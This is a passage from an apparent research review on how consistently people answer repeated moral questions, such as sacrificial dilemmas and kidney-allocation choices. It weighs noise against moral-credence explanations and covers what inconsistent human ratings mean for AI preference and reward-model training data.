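Luke and Gawronski found much more stability when they measured people's general moral tendencies twice, a month apart. They used the CNI model, which Gawronski, Ng and Dale describe in *Moral-Dilemma Judgments*. A person who refuses to press the switch might care little about the five workers, care a great deal about the rule against killing, or just prefer to do nothing. To separate these motives, researchers compare answers to four kinds of dilemma. In each, a moral norm either forbids or requires the action, and acting does either more good than harm or more harm than good. Researchers use the pattern of answers to estimate a person's sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to norms (N) and general preference for inaction (I).

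*Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* reports correlations over time above 0.80 for C and N, but only 0.41 for I. The C and N correlations are higher than any first-to-second-round correlation for a single dilemma.

These results don't conflict, because the CNI model describes tendencies as probabilities. On any dilemma, a person follows the consequences with probability C. If they don't, they follow the norm with probability N, and if they follow neither, they choose inaction with probability I. Suppose someone's values are always C = 0.3, N = 0.4 and I = 0.5. In the gas dilemma, where the consequences favour pressing the switch and the norm forbids it, they press it with probability

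0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.51.

This person's tendencies never change, but if they answer afresh each time, their flip rate on the gas dilemma is about 50%.

Combining many answers also averages out much of the variation. According to *To kill or not to kill*, researchers originally estimated the three tendencies from 24 dilemmas, and a later version has 48. Suppose a person has a 60% chance of choosing the option with the better consequences on each dilemma. If they answer the same dilemma twice, their answers will differ 48% of the time. But the share of dilemmas on which they choose that option will typically be within ten percentage points of 60% over 24 dilemmas, and within seven over 48.

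Averaging does not always produce a stable score. The preference for inaction was not very stable, although researchers estimated it from the same answers as the other two tendencies. In the only study before Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's, Helzer and colleagues averaged each person's yes-or-no answers to five dilemmas, and the averages from two sessions correlated at 0.66. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong treat their own 0.66 as a replication, although it is the typical correlation for a single dilemma rather than for an average. The average of five yes-or-no answers seems to have been no more stable than one rating on a seven-point scale, perhaps because a rating contains more information than a yes or no.

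An AI system could therefore learn fairly reliably how much weight someone gives to consequences and still mispredict their answer to a particular case next week.

People may also be more consistent about moral convictions they already hold than about unfamiliar cases. In five longitudinal studies covering 19 topics, Luttrell and Togans (2021) found that people's attitudes changed less over time the more they saw those attitudes as moral. The effect varied by topic, but it remained when the researchers controlled for how certain or ambivalent people were. Two people who report being equally sure can therefore differ in how consistently they answer, which is a problem for any simple conversion of answer frequencies into credences.

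### Kidney patients over two weeks

Boerstler and colleagues repeated their questions many more times. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each session. Six of the pairs, a different set in each study, appeared in every session, once in the first study and twice in the second, so participants in the second study could see each one up to twenty times. The researchers chose three of the six to be easy and three to be controversial. They analysed only participants who gave at least half of the 600 answers requested, which left 19 of the 30 people recruited for the first study and 52 of the 82 recruited for the second.

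In one easy pair from the second study, patient A would gain twenty years of life and patient B only five. A also had more dependants, a longer wait and a healthier weight, while B's only advantage was being able to work more hours. Response stability was 99.0% on this pair and slightly higher on the other two easy pairs. On the three controversial pairs, it was between 85.8% and 87.9%. The pairs meant to be controversial in the first study had higher stability, at 90% to 95%, but only one of them divided participants much.

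An average stability of 86% means that people gave their less common answer to a pair 14% of the time on average. The corresponding long-run flip rate is 14% if all the inconsistency comes from people who choose between the two options at random, 24% if everyone is equally inconsistent, and otherwise somewhere in between. The controversial kidney pairs were therefore at least about as unstable as the sacrificial dilemmas. In the second study, 47 of the 52 people changed their answer to at least one repeated pair.

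The patients in the easy pair above differ on all five features, just as they do in the controversial pairs, yet almost nobody answered the easy pair inconsistently. This suggests that people's inconsistency on the controversial pairs doesn't come from losing track when they compare several features at once.

Consistency depended more on how close in priority a person considered the two patients. Boerstler and colleagues used each participant's answers to estimate how much weight that participant gave each feature, and then calculated a priority score for each patient. On the controversial pairs, people were more consistent when the two patients' scores were further apart, with a rank correlation of 0.54. The same strength-of-preference effect appears in choices between gambles.

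### Slow answers

In the second study, people took longer to give their unusual answers than their usual ones, which suggests that they weren't contradicting themselves because they were rushing. On the pair that split participants almost evenly, people took an average of 9.1 seconds to give their usual answer and 13.7 seconds to give the other one. The differences on the other two controversial pairs were smaller, at 1.4 and 3.3 seconds, and on all three pairs the median was six seconds for usual answers and eight for unusual ones. People also rarely took back a choice at the confirmation prompt described earlier.

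These findings are good evidence against haste as the main cause of the changes, but they are compatible with most of the other explanations. A person will answer slowly if they find the claims nearly equal, are torn between two principles, or are forming a preference on the spot. The drift-diffusion model with closing barriers also predicts that unusual answers will be slow, even from someone with a settled preference. And a participant who stopped to answer the phone would have a long response time without having deliberated.

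By the response-time condition described earlier, if a person's less frequent answers are also their slower ones, they probably prefer the more frequent answer on average. This pattern also doesn't look like Ben's, since both of his standpoints should often produce quick answers. So the typical participant probably leaned towards their usual answer and was less sure, or less strongly inclined, when they gave a different one.

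However, the researchers pooled answers from different people to make this comparison. If people who answer slowly also tend to be less consistent, unusual answers will be slower on average even if nobody slows down when giving one. There is weak evidence of this, since participants who took longer over a controversial pair were slightly less stable on it (a correlation of −0.16). Comparing each person's unusual answers with their own usual ones would show whether people slow down when they give an unusual one.

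### A larger kidney study

Keswani and colleagues ran a similar experiment with more people and fewer sessions. They analysed the 404 participants who gave valid responses in at least three of five sessions. Each patient was described by eight features, including past violent crimes and drinking habits. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. In two pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In another two, two features favoured each patient and the other four were equal. In the last two, four features favoured each patient.

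On average, between 6% and 20% of a person's answers to the same question differed from their usual answer. These percentages don't measure how often a person's answer changed from one repetition to the next. Instability was lowest on the pairs with seven features on one side. Keswani and colleagues define response stability in words as the fraction of answers that deviate from a person's usual answer, but their formula gives the fraction that match it. The formula must be right, because they say that the measure runs from 0.5 to 1, and no more than half of someone's answers can deviate from their usual one. The published conference version repeats the mistaken wording.

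The inconsistency is also larger than it looks. Participants saw each repeated pair only six to ten times, and with so few answers, even someone tossing a coin would give their less frequent answer only about 34% to 38% of the time on average. On the least stable pairs, participants were more than halfway from perfect consistency to guessing.

The researchers then used regression to see what predicted response stability. They found three associations:

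- Difficulty: stability fell by about 4 percentage points for each unit by which a person's scores for the two patients moved closer together.
- Number of features: people who spread their attention over more features were less stable. Someone who weighed four features equally would be about 8 points less stable than someone who weighed two.
- Response time: slower answers went with lower stability, by about 8 points between the fastest and slowest ends of a scale that runs from 0 to 1.

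### Whether difficulty rules out noise

Keswani and colleagues conclude from these associations that instability is not just random noise, because it depends on mental factors such as how difficult people found a pair. This is true if "random noise" means answers that have nothing to do with the patients. Participants were not equally inconsistent on easy and hard pairs, as they would have been if they had simply ignored the screen on one question in five.

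But answers can still depend on the patients under the noise reading. Random disturbances reverse small preferences more often than large ones, so a regression on Ana's answers would also show that difficulty predicts instability, even though noise causes all her flips.

To measure the difficulty of a repeated pair, Keswani and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each participant's answers to the other pairs, rather than asking participants how hard the pair was. They called the pair difficult if the model gave its two patients similar scores. Bradley–Terry is a random utility model, so the association they found between difficulty and inconsistent answers is what a noise model predicts, and it hardly counts as evidence against noise.

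The credence reading makes the same prediction. People should be less sure who has the better claim when the claims are close, and if they answer in proportion to their credence, they will flip more often. The prediction also holds for Ben, who flips only on pairs where his two standpoints favour different patients. A model fitted to all his answers would roughly average the standpoints, so it would tend to give the patients in those pairs similar scores and classify the pairs as difficult.

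Noise can also exaggerate the associations. A Bradley–Terry model measures the gap between patients relative to the noise in a person's answers, so someone who answers erratically gets smaller weights and appears to find every pair difficult. Boerstler and colleagues avoided this by rescaling each participant's weights to the same overall size, and still found that close pairs were less stable. The larger study defines difficulty without this rescaling, though its regression does allow some people to be less stable than others in general. Erratic answers also tend to produce small, haphazard weights on all eight features, which would make a person seem to weigh many things at once.

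A more informative test would compare how often people change their answers within a session and between sessions. If Ben keeps one standpoint for a whole session, he will give the same answer both times he sees a pair that day, and change it only on another day. Ana's independent errors would make her equally inconsistent within and between sessions. Both kidney projects have suitable data, because participants saw the repeated pairs twice per session. Even if answers changed more between sessions, a shift in moral standpoint might not be the cause, since people may remember an answer from a few minutes ago, and a mood can last as long as a standpoint.

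### Whether people's priorities change

Both kidney projects also looked for changes in how people weighed the features. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate statistical model on each session's answers and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, a person's models from two sessions agreed on 79.6% of pairs, which is surprisingly close to the 73.4% agreement between models of different people.

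Part of the explanation is that nobody can learn a person's priorities perfectly from 60 answers. To allow for this, the researchers invented participants who each followed a fixed rule, such as giving the kidney to whoever had waited longer and using other features only to break ties. Models of these participants agreed across sessions only 88.6% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining gap, between that figure and the 79.6% for real participants, as evidence that real people change how they decide.

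The comparison doesn't establish this, because the invented participants never made errors. Someone like Ana, with fixed priorities and noisy answers, would also produce session models that differ from each other more than a perfect rule-follower's. A better baseline would be an invented participant with fixed priorities and a realistic amount of noise.

Keswani and colleagues' measure of "model stability" has the same weakness. It is the agreement between models of a person's different sessions, adjusted for chance. They divided participants at the median on both response stability and model stability, which gave four groups:

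| Answers to repeated pairs | Models of each session | People | How the weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Increasing reliance on the most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | The same, but starting with more features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Many features throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Many features throughout, with large shifts in their weights |

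About three quarters of participants were stable on both measures or unstable on both. Keswani and colleagues suggest that people with stable answers might simplify their approach because they are tired or have worked out what matters to them, while people who are unstable on both measures might be changing their priorities or just answering more randomly.

For that last group, they report that shifts in the weights grew from session to session, with a correlation of 0.74. But their measure adds up the squared changes since the first session, so it can only increase. It would increase for Ana too, since noise alters her estimated weights each time. The size of the shifts is more informative than their growth, but noise inflates the size as well.

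Better evidence of real change is that models agreed slightly less when their sessions were further apart, with a correlation of −0.12 between agreement and the time between sessions. If priorities and noise had both stayed constant, the time between sessions should have made no difference. Some people's priorities therefore probably do drift over a week or two, but not by much on average.

### How unstable answers affect predictions

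Keswani and colleagues also tested how well AI models could predict people's choices. One model, a small neural network that gave patients Bradley–Terry scores, was trained separately on each person's answers. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The gap was only 5 points for a version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, trained on everyone's answers together. But GPT-2 predicted individuals' choices less accurately in every group, so its smaller gap is not an advantage.

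A model's error can be higher because the person answers inconsistently, even if the model is right about their preferences. If someone gives their preferred answer only 80% of the time, a model that is right about all their preferences will still be wrong about 20% of their answers. Suppose a model is right about 90% of the person's settled preferences, and the person departs from them 20% of the time whether or not the model is right. The model's measured error will be 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 26%, although it is wrong about only 10% of the preferences. On the credence reading, the measured error is misleading in a different way, because a model that has to name one patient is not scored on whether it detects that the person is torn.

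Constant noise is a less likely explanation when the error rate rises over time. For people who were unstable on both measures, models trained on the first, third or fourth session made more errors the further the person had gone beyond the training questions. The trend was weaker for models trained on the second session (*p* = 0.06). These people may have been changing their priorities, or their answers may have become noisier as they tired of the task. An AI system would need to update its model only if their priorities had changed. Someone would then still have to decide whether the system should follow the person's earlier or later view.

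### Participants, patients and intervals

All these participants were members of the public judging invented cases, with nothing at stake. Keswani and colleagues' sessions took about 22 minutes on average, and people probably didn't treat the fiftieth pair of patients as they would a decision about a real kidney. Transplant doctors might be more consistent because they have thought about these trade-offs before, but Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite studies in which moral philosophers were affected by some of the same irrelevant influences as everyone else.

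Many people also dropped out. Only 29 of the 82 people in Boerstler and colleagues' second study gave all the answers requested. In the larger study, 1,227 people passed the attention checks, but only 404 completed three sessions and 132 completed all five. People who keep coming back are probably more conscientious than those who leave, so the rate of inconsistency in the original samples may be higher. Both teams also discarded unusually slow answers, a common precaution against distraction. If slow answers are less stable, this removed some of the inconsistency the teams wanted to measure.

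Each study repeated only six cases, which the researchers did not choose at random. Boerstler and colleagues wanted some pairs that nearly everyone would agree on and some that would divide people, while Keswani and colleagues used a pilot study to find pairs with a wide range of disagreement. A figure such as 14% or 20% therefore describes how people respond to those particular cases, not how often they contradict themselves about morality in general. A different choice of patients could have produced almost any figure between 0% and 50%.

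The intervals between repetitions were short, from a few minutes within a session to about two weeks overall. Over days, some people may remember their earlier answers and repeat them to seem consistent, despite the changed names and shuffled features. Intervals of months or years give people more time to forget their answers, but also more time to change their minds for good reasons.

None of these researchers asked people how sure they were each time they judged a case, which is the most serious gap in the evidence for choosing between the noise reading and the credence reading. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest adding a confidence rating to each judgment. If people who said they were 70% sure also gave their less usual answer about 30% of the time, that would support the credence reading much more directly than any pattern of changed answers can on its own.

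## What people do when they can report doubt or reconsider

A forced choice shows which answer a person picked, but not whether they were in doubt. In other studies, people could say they were unsure, decline to choose, or reconsider their answers. If people change their answers because they are partly convinced of each side, the changes should be most common among people who say they are unsure and on questions they would rather not decide. Reconsidering should also help them less than it would if the changes were noise, because people can correct a slip by looking again but can't remove a real moral doubt that way unless they find a new reason.

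### How sure people say they are

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong recommend asking people how sure they are about a moral case and then repeating the case later. This would be the most direct check, but there seems to be no published study that does it. The nearest evidence comes from gambles, where people who reported wider intervals of uncertainty also varied their choices more.

To tell the two readings apart, a study of moral cases would need to check whether people's flip rates match how sure they say they are. If each answer is a single draw from a person's beliefs, someone who is 90% sure should have a flip rate of 0.18, and someone who is 60% sure a flip rate of 0.48. A general link between doubt and flips would not be enough, because both readings predict it. Close calls probably make people less sure as well as less consistent.

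Researchers could also ask how much better one option seems. Suppose two groups think patient A has a slightly stronger claim, but only one group is certain of it. On the credence reading, the certain group should hardly ever change their answers, whereas on the noise reading they should change them about as often as the other group, because both see an equally small difference between the patients.

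### Declining to choose between two patients

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, and let some of them toss a coin instead of choosing. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of young dependants. In a first study, 62 people could toss a coin on any of 15 pairs, while another 60 had to choose a patient every time.

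One group could toss a coin instead of choosing between two patients, and did so in 30% of their answers. A second group had to choose, and picked the less popular patient 17% of the time. Researchers often assume that people who toss a coin see the patients as equal and would split evenly if forced to choose, which would have made the figure about 23%. If the coin-tossers had instead leaned the same way as everyone else, it would have been 11%. McElfresh and colleagues rejected both assumptions, but their test treated a person's 15 answers as independent, so the result is less certain than it looks. If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who wanted a coin but couldn't have one chose the less popular patient about 29% of the time.

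For one pair of patients, 35 of the 62 people who could opt for a coin toss did so, yet 54 of the 60 who had to choose picked the same patient. McElfresh and colleagues describe a similar pattern for two patients who differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. Most people would rather toss a coin, but they overwhelmingly pick the lighter drinker when they have to choose.

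These people would probably pick the lighter drinker again if someone repeated the question. Some may be certain that one drink shouldn't decide who gets a kidney, and pick the lighter drinker only because they must pick someone. Others may think that the drink probably doesn't matter but might. For them, the lighter drinker is the safe choice, so they can be morally uncertain without ever changing their answer.

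### Five reasons to toss a coin

McElfresh and colleagues then collected 40 answers from each of 264 people, half of whom could toss a coin, and compared five models of why people decline to choose. Each is a random utility model with a third option, the coin, which has its own score. In the simplest model, people toss a coin when the patients' claims are close. If *g* is A's lead over B and λ is the person's fondness for coins, then

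P(coin) = e^λ / (e^λ + e^*g* + e^(−*g*)).

With λ = 1, the person tosses a coin 58% of the time when the patients are equal, 27% when the lead is 2, and 5% when it is 4.

The table gives the number of people whose answers each model predicted best. It leaves out 26 people who could have tossed a coin but never did.

| Model | Coin allowed (106 people) | Forced choice (132 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Coin when the claims are close | 29 | 26 |
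| Coin when the claims are far apart | 11 | 31 |
| Coin when neither patient has a strong claim | 8 | 1 |
| Coin when both patients have strong claims | 22 | 1 |
| Coin unless one patient is better on every feature | 0 | 2 |
| Standard logit model | 5 | 4 |
| Random answers | 1 | 6 |
| Neural network | 30 | 61 |

No single reason explains why everyone who could toss a coin did so. The most common reason was that the patients' claims were close, but the model based on this reason was the best for only 27% of these people. The neural network was the best for slightly more, although its typical performance on new answers was worse than random guessing because it overfit the only 20 training answers it had per person. Oddly, some people seem to toss a coin even when one patient has a much stronger claim. They may think it unfair always to pass over the patient with the weaker claim, but the data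 can't confirm this.

None of the five models includes moral credence. Someone torn between two principles would probably look like someone who found the claims close, so a good fit for the close-claims model doesn't favour either reading.

In McElfresh and colleagues' models of forced choice, a person who wants to flip a coin but can't either thinks again until they favour a patient or picks one at random. Suppose someone would choose A 50% of the time, B 10% and a coin flip 40%. If they pick at random whenever they want to flip a coin, they will answer A 70% of the time and B 30%. Two thirds of their B answers would come from moments when they favoured neither patient, so a system that inferred a credence of 0.3 in B would read too much into them. If the person thinks again instead, they will answer A 83% of the time.

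McElfresh and colleagues also report that the two models based on the difference between the claims predict forced choices better than the standard logit model. The comparison may be unfair because the researchers limited every feature's weight to between −1 and 1, and the same weights produce log-odds twice as large in those two models as in models that score each patient separately. The two models that score patients separately fit the forced choices no better than the standard one.

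A coin toss is also an imperfect sign of doubt. McElfresh and colleagues suggest that people often use it to avoid a difficult decision, and perhaps responsibility for the result. Others may be sure that a coin is the fairest method. The experiment had no repeated pairs either, so it can't show whether the people who toss coins are the same people who change their answers. Adding a coin-toss option to one session of a repeated kidney study would be a fairly easy way to test this.

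### Coin tosses by language models

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) put similar questions to language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now old. The models chose to toss a coin much less often than people did. Dickerson and colleagues also replaced the coin with other ways to avoid choosing, such as answering that both patients deserve the kidney or that more information is needed, but the models still rarely used them.

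When the models had to choose, they answered 14 questions 60 times each and gave their less common answer between 0.2% and 6% of the time. The figure for people was 17%, but it combines disagreement between people with inconsistency within each person, so it doesn't show that individuals are less consistent than the models.

The models' answers also depended on the order in which information appeared. When the researchers changed the order of the questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash switched its usual answer on 43% of the pairs. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so on 36% of them when the descriptions of the two patients swapped places. Testing only with repeated, identical prompts would have made these models' preferences look settled.

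Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 3,960 human answers, some of which were decisions to toss a coin. None of the models had tossed a coin before the training. They often did afterwards, but in over 60% of those cases the person had chosen a patient. The models also did not toss a coin in over 75% of the cases where the person had.

This may be due as much to differences among people as to the models' limitations. The patients' details may not contain enough information to predict when a particular person will decline to choose, since people vary in how readily they toss a coin and the training questions apparently didn't describe the person answering. The best of the four models predicted 66% of people's answers, about the same as the 67% predicted by a small neural network trained only on these data.

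### What people say about their doubts

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about kidney allocation. Each person judged three pairs of patients and explained their choices. Two of the pairs came from the study by Boerstler and colleagues, where many people had changed their answers to those pairs.

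Six of the 20 lacked confidence in their judgments, and some of them wanted to know more about the patients. Missing information could lead people to change their answers even if they had no moral uncertainty. If a profile doesn't give a dependant's age, someone might imagine a toddler in one session and a teenager in the next. Experimenters can stipulate some facts, but a short profile leaves out many that people care about.

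During the interview, four people changed their minds about whether some feature of the patients mattered. Two of them did so when the interviewer asked why dependants were important. Another had said that a patient's working hours should be irrelevant, but later decided that they indicated quality of life after the transplant. These people seem to have been working out their views as they spoke, perhaps partly because someone was asking them for reasons. Their changes don't look like slips or repeated draws from a fixed set of credences.

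Some people found a pair difficult but had a rule for settling it. The person who had changed their mind about working hours felt that the positives and negatives of another pair cancelled out, so they chose whoever had waited longer. A person who always breaks ties this way will give the same answer every time, however torn they feel. But nobody judged the same pair again later, so we can't tell from the interviews whether the people who expressed doubt were less consistent than the others.

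It is also unclear whether people can separate moral doubts from factual ones. Theisen (2024) developed a questionnaire to find out in *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty*. In it, 265 people described a moral issue they were unsure about and rated statements about their uncertainty. Their ratings showed three kinds of doubt: a lack of information, unclear consequences, and uncertainty about norms, which is what philosophers usually mean by moral uncertainty.

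Theisen then asked another 402 people to judge eight invented scenarios, varying how certain the facts were and how strongly the values conflicted. Uncertain facts mainly raised scores for factual doubt, and conflicting values mainly raised scores for doubt about norms, though each also had a smaller effect on the other score. People can therefore report moral doubt separately from factual doubt, as the credence reading requires.

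But people who report moral doubt may not be reporting a credence in the philosophers' sense. In two further studies, Theisen asked people what it meant to be unsure about a moral question. In the first, the most common interpretation was ambivalence, or conflicting attitudes. Theisen made the answer options more precise for the second, and people interpreted more than two thirds of the cases as uncertainty about their own or their culture's values. Few thought of it as uncertainty about an objective moral fact.

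Someone who says they are 70% sure that patient A should get the kidney may mean they are 70% sure that their own values favor A. If so, being unsure what is right is nearly the same for them as being unsure what they prefer, and asking for the probability that giving the kidney to A is "objectively right" could produce a number that means very little.

Compromises can be as hard to interpret as coin tosses. Theisen discusses experiments by Guzmán and colleagues in which people facing a sacrificial dilemma could choose options between the two extremes, and often did. Those who did may have been convinced that a compromise was best, or may have been hedging because they didn't know which extreme was right.

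### Looking at inconsistent answers again

Researchers can also ask people to reconsider. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) describes a pilot with 148 people and two larger studies with 451 and 1,313. The cases came in pairs that the researchers considered morally equivalent, so a consistent person should have rated both the same. In the largest study, participants rated five pairs on a six-point scale and rated the two cases differently in 62% of pairs. In those pairs, the ratings differed by only about 1.7 points on average.

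Participants then rated everything again in one of three ways. One group saw the cases one at a time, as before. Another saw both cases of a pair on the same screen. A third did the same, but first looked at their own earlier ratings and said whether those ratings were consistent. The inconsistency score in the table is the sum of the differences between a person's two ratings in each of the five pairs, and ranges from 0 to 25.

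| | One at a time | Together | Together, after the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency score, first round | 5.11 | 5.10 | 5.26 |
| Inconsistency score, second round | 3.68 | 2.98 | 2.82 |
| Inconsistent pairs that became consistent | 38% | 52% | 51% |
| Inconsistent pairs with the same difference as before | 37% | 25% | 29% |

Some inconsistent pairs would have become consistent by chance, since people with noisy ratings won't make the same errors twice. But chance can't easily explain the lower scores in the second round, because those scores also include the pairs that were consistent at first. If people had answered again with the same amount of noise, the average score would have changed little.

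Seeing the cases together clearly helped. The average person's score fell by 38%, compared with 23% in the group that saw the cases one at a time. Adding the explicit prompt may have helped a little more, with a fall of 48%, but the difference between the groups that saw the cases together with and without the prompt was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). People who recognised that they had been inconsistent were more likely to fix it, but some recognised it and changed nothing, while others became more consistent without recognising it. A prompt may do little because people are bad at judging themselves. *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others’ moral judgments than their own?* (Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 814 and 1,623 people in the UK, in which people noticed inconsistency more readily in other people's judgments than in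 their own.

These results somewhat favour the noise reading. People had no new information about the cases, yet they removed a good part of their inconsistency when they had the chance, as they would if they regarded it as a mistake. But a person torn between two principles can also become consistent by applying one of them to both cases, and might apply the other to both a week later. The study measured whether people treated two similar cases alike, not whether they would judge one case the same way on two occasions.

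The inconsistencies that remained are hard to interpret too. Some people may have been unable to decide which rating to change. Others may have disagreed with the researchers that the two cases were morally equivalent, in which case they had nothing to correct.

### Changes caused by presentation

The wording and layout of a question can also push people's moral answers in a particular direction. McDonald et al. (2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that described the same moral choice in positive or negative terms, such as lives saved or lives lost. Among experiments that showed each wording to different people, the average effect was half a standard deviation. It fell to 0.22 standard deviations after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish striking results. If attitudes follow a bell curve, that effect would turn a 50–50 split into about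 59–41.

Comparing different people's answers can't reveal how many individuals would change their own. A shift from 50 people in 100 to 59 could mean that nine people would switch, or that 29 would switch one way and 20 the other. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, therefore tested four kinds of framing effect on the same people, and concluded that the results strengthened the case that some moral judgments are unreliable. In a study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), even a high level of academic expertise on the issues did not appear to reduce the effects of wording or question order.

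People can reverse a moral comparison when they see two actions together instead of separately. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) ran six studies with 719 people in total, who judged killing one person directly to save many others and killing one person indirectly to save a few. People thought the direct killing was worse when they rated the actions separately, but thought the indirect killing was worse when they saw the actions together. The reversal also appeared when the same people judged the actions both ways. It may happen because the number of lives saved is hard to evaluate without another number beside it, whereas a direct killing seems bad even without a comparison.

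Neither of the main readings explains this well. Random noise would change answers in both directions, but here most of the changes caused by the layout go in one direction. A credence shouldn't depend on the layout, unless seeing the actions together makes people notice a reason they had overlooked. Landy and colleagues conclude that people sometimes construct their moral judgments in the moment, depending on the task.

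That conclusion seems right for these dilemmas, but it can't explain most of the flips in the kidney and dilemma studies, where people saw the repeated questions in nearly the same form each time. Someone whose judgment depends on the layout could answer very consistently if the layout never changed.

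## Inconsistent ratings in AI training data

People who rate AI outputs for training rarely see the same item twice, so developers usually can't tell whether someone would give the same rating again. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology for studies that had checked whether people repeated their ratings. They found 56, which is very few even allowing for the many papers that had no human ratings to check.

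More than half of the 56 papers were about machine translation. Fifteen gave too little detail to work out the time between the two ratings, and most of the others repeated items within one session, when people may remember their first answer. None discussed the possibility that an annotator's inconsistency might be informative in itself. Abercrombie and colleagues argue that researchers who don't check for inconsistency in effect assume that annotators always agree with themselves, so that all variation comes from differences between people.

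### Annotators who rated twice

To test that assumption, Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 people label 200 short texts and label them again two weeks later. The labels changed 26% of the time, with individual rates between about 18% and 33%. The researchers had picked texts that earlier annotators disagreed about, so these rates are for hard cases. One of the four tasks, deciding whether a text was offensive, is fairly close to a moral judgment. People changed their offensiveness labels 26% of the time, compared with 31% for sentiment and 27% for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

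*Consistency is Key* also suggests that if annotators disagree with each other but each is consistent, they probably have different perspectives. If they also disagree with themselves, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult. But two researchers who labelled the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward often disagreed, and their final labels did not predict how consistent the annotators had been.

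*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a retest that is closer to AI training. Ten people compared pairs of AI responses to their own past questions, and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. Even when they had first called a response "much better", they preferred it again only 74% of the time, compared with 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The strength-of-preference effect predicts a difference in this direction, but with ten people it could easily be chance. Some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other response.

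Some ratings are much more consistent. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports that when annotators used a five-point scale to rate how similar two AI responses were, no repeated rating differed from the original by more than one point.

Changing the form of a question can matter as much as changing the annotator. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 students scored AI responses one at a time and, separately, chose between the same responses in pairs. A student's scores and choices agreed 60% of the time, while two students choosing between the same pair agreed 59% of the time. Many of the mismatches involved a tie. Outright contradictions were less common within one student (12%) than between two students (19%).

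Annotators may not remember what they chose. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI responses and then explain their choice. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the one they had picked. People noticed only 9% of these swaps, and some praised the response they had rejected. Wu takes this as evidence that people construct preferences while answering. But someone who forgets an unfamiliar paragraph might still choose it again, and the experiment didn't ask anyone to choose between the same two responses again. People notice more swaps when they care about the subject. In earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes that Wu cites, they noticed between a third and a half.

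### Answers from people with no opinion

Ghafouri and colleagues think developers should find out whether ratings express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They begin with Converse's 1964 argument that non-attitudes exist, based on weak correlations between people's answers to the same political questions months apart. Later researchers found that people without an opinion often answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that the results change sharply when "don't know" is an option. Answers given without an opinion also don't predict what people do or what they think about related issues.

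The additional evidence is important because a weak correlation over time doesn't establish non-attitudes by itself. Answers from people who are torn, or who change their minds, would also correlate weakly.

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four types and recommend a different treatment for each:

- Non-attitudes contain no information about values, so developers should exclude them or give them less weight.
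- Constructed preferences contain some information, but they depend on what was salient at the time. Developers should ask better questions and interpret the answers cautiously.
- Measurement artifacts come from confusion or carelessness, which calls for fixing the task or screening the annotators.
- Genuine preferences are suitable for training, even if some are not fully settled.

They suggest repeating questions, rewording them, changing the order of the options and comparing answers to related questions. None of these checks would catch an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant something else, because that annotator's answers would be consistent.

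Their objection to random utility models is based on the distinction between types. Suppose three annotators each choose response A over response B in three out of four comparisons. The first weighs accuracy against kindness and usually favors accuracy. The second has no opinion and picks at random. The third always picks whichever response comes first, which is A three times. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to each person's answers would give all three the same score difference, the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

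Only the first annotator has a weak preference of the kind Ghafouri and colleagues would accept for training. The second annotator's record is unsurprising, since someone tossing a coin will split four answers three to one half the time. More repetitions would identify the coin-tosser, and swapping the order would identify the third annotator. The first annotator resembles the people in Zaller and Feldman's account of surveys.

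A more detailed noise model could include separate terms for annotators, questions and the order of options. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the four types would still need different treatment. That seems right, but their proposal then depends on being able to tell the types apart.

### Similar prompts with different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues reanalysed two public datasets to see how common inconsistency is. The first, from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models, many of them about values or controversial topics. Participants rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it to them. In the second, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was,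 from 0 to 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to measure how similar the prompts were in meaning, then checked how often one person had scored two similar prompts at least 15 points apart. This happened in 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) in PRISM and 240 of 673 pairs (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

They chose 15 points because it was roughly one standard deviation of the gaps between paired scores, which they say makes it more than ordinary noise. But if the gaps follow a bell curve centred on zero, 32% of them will be larger than one standard deviation, however careful the annotators are. An appendix tests stricter cut-offs on a wider set of 3,000 PluriHarms pairs. Requiring a gap of two standard deviations, calculated separately for each person, lowers the share of pairs counted as inconsistent from 37% to 15%.

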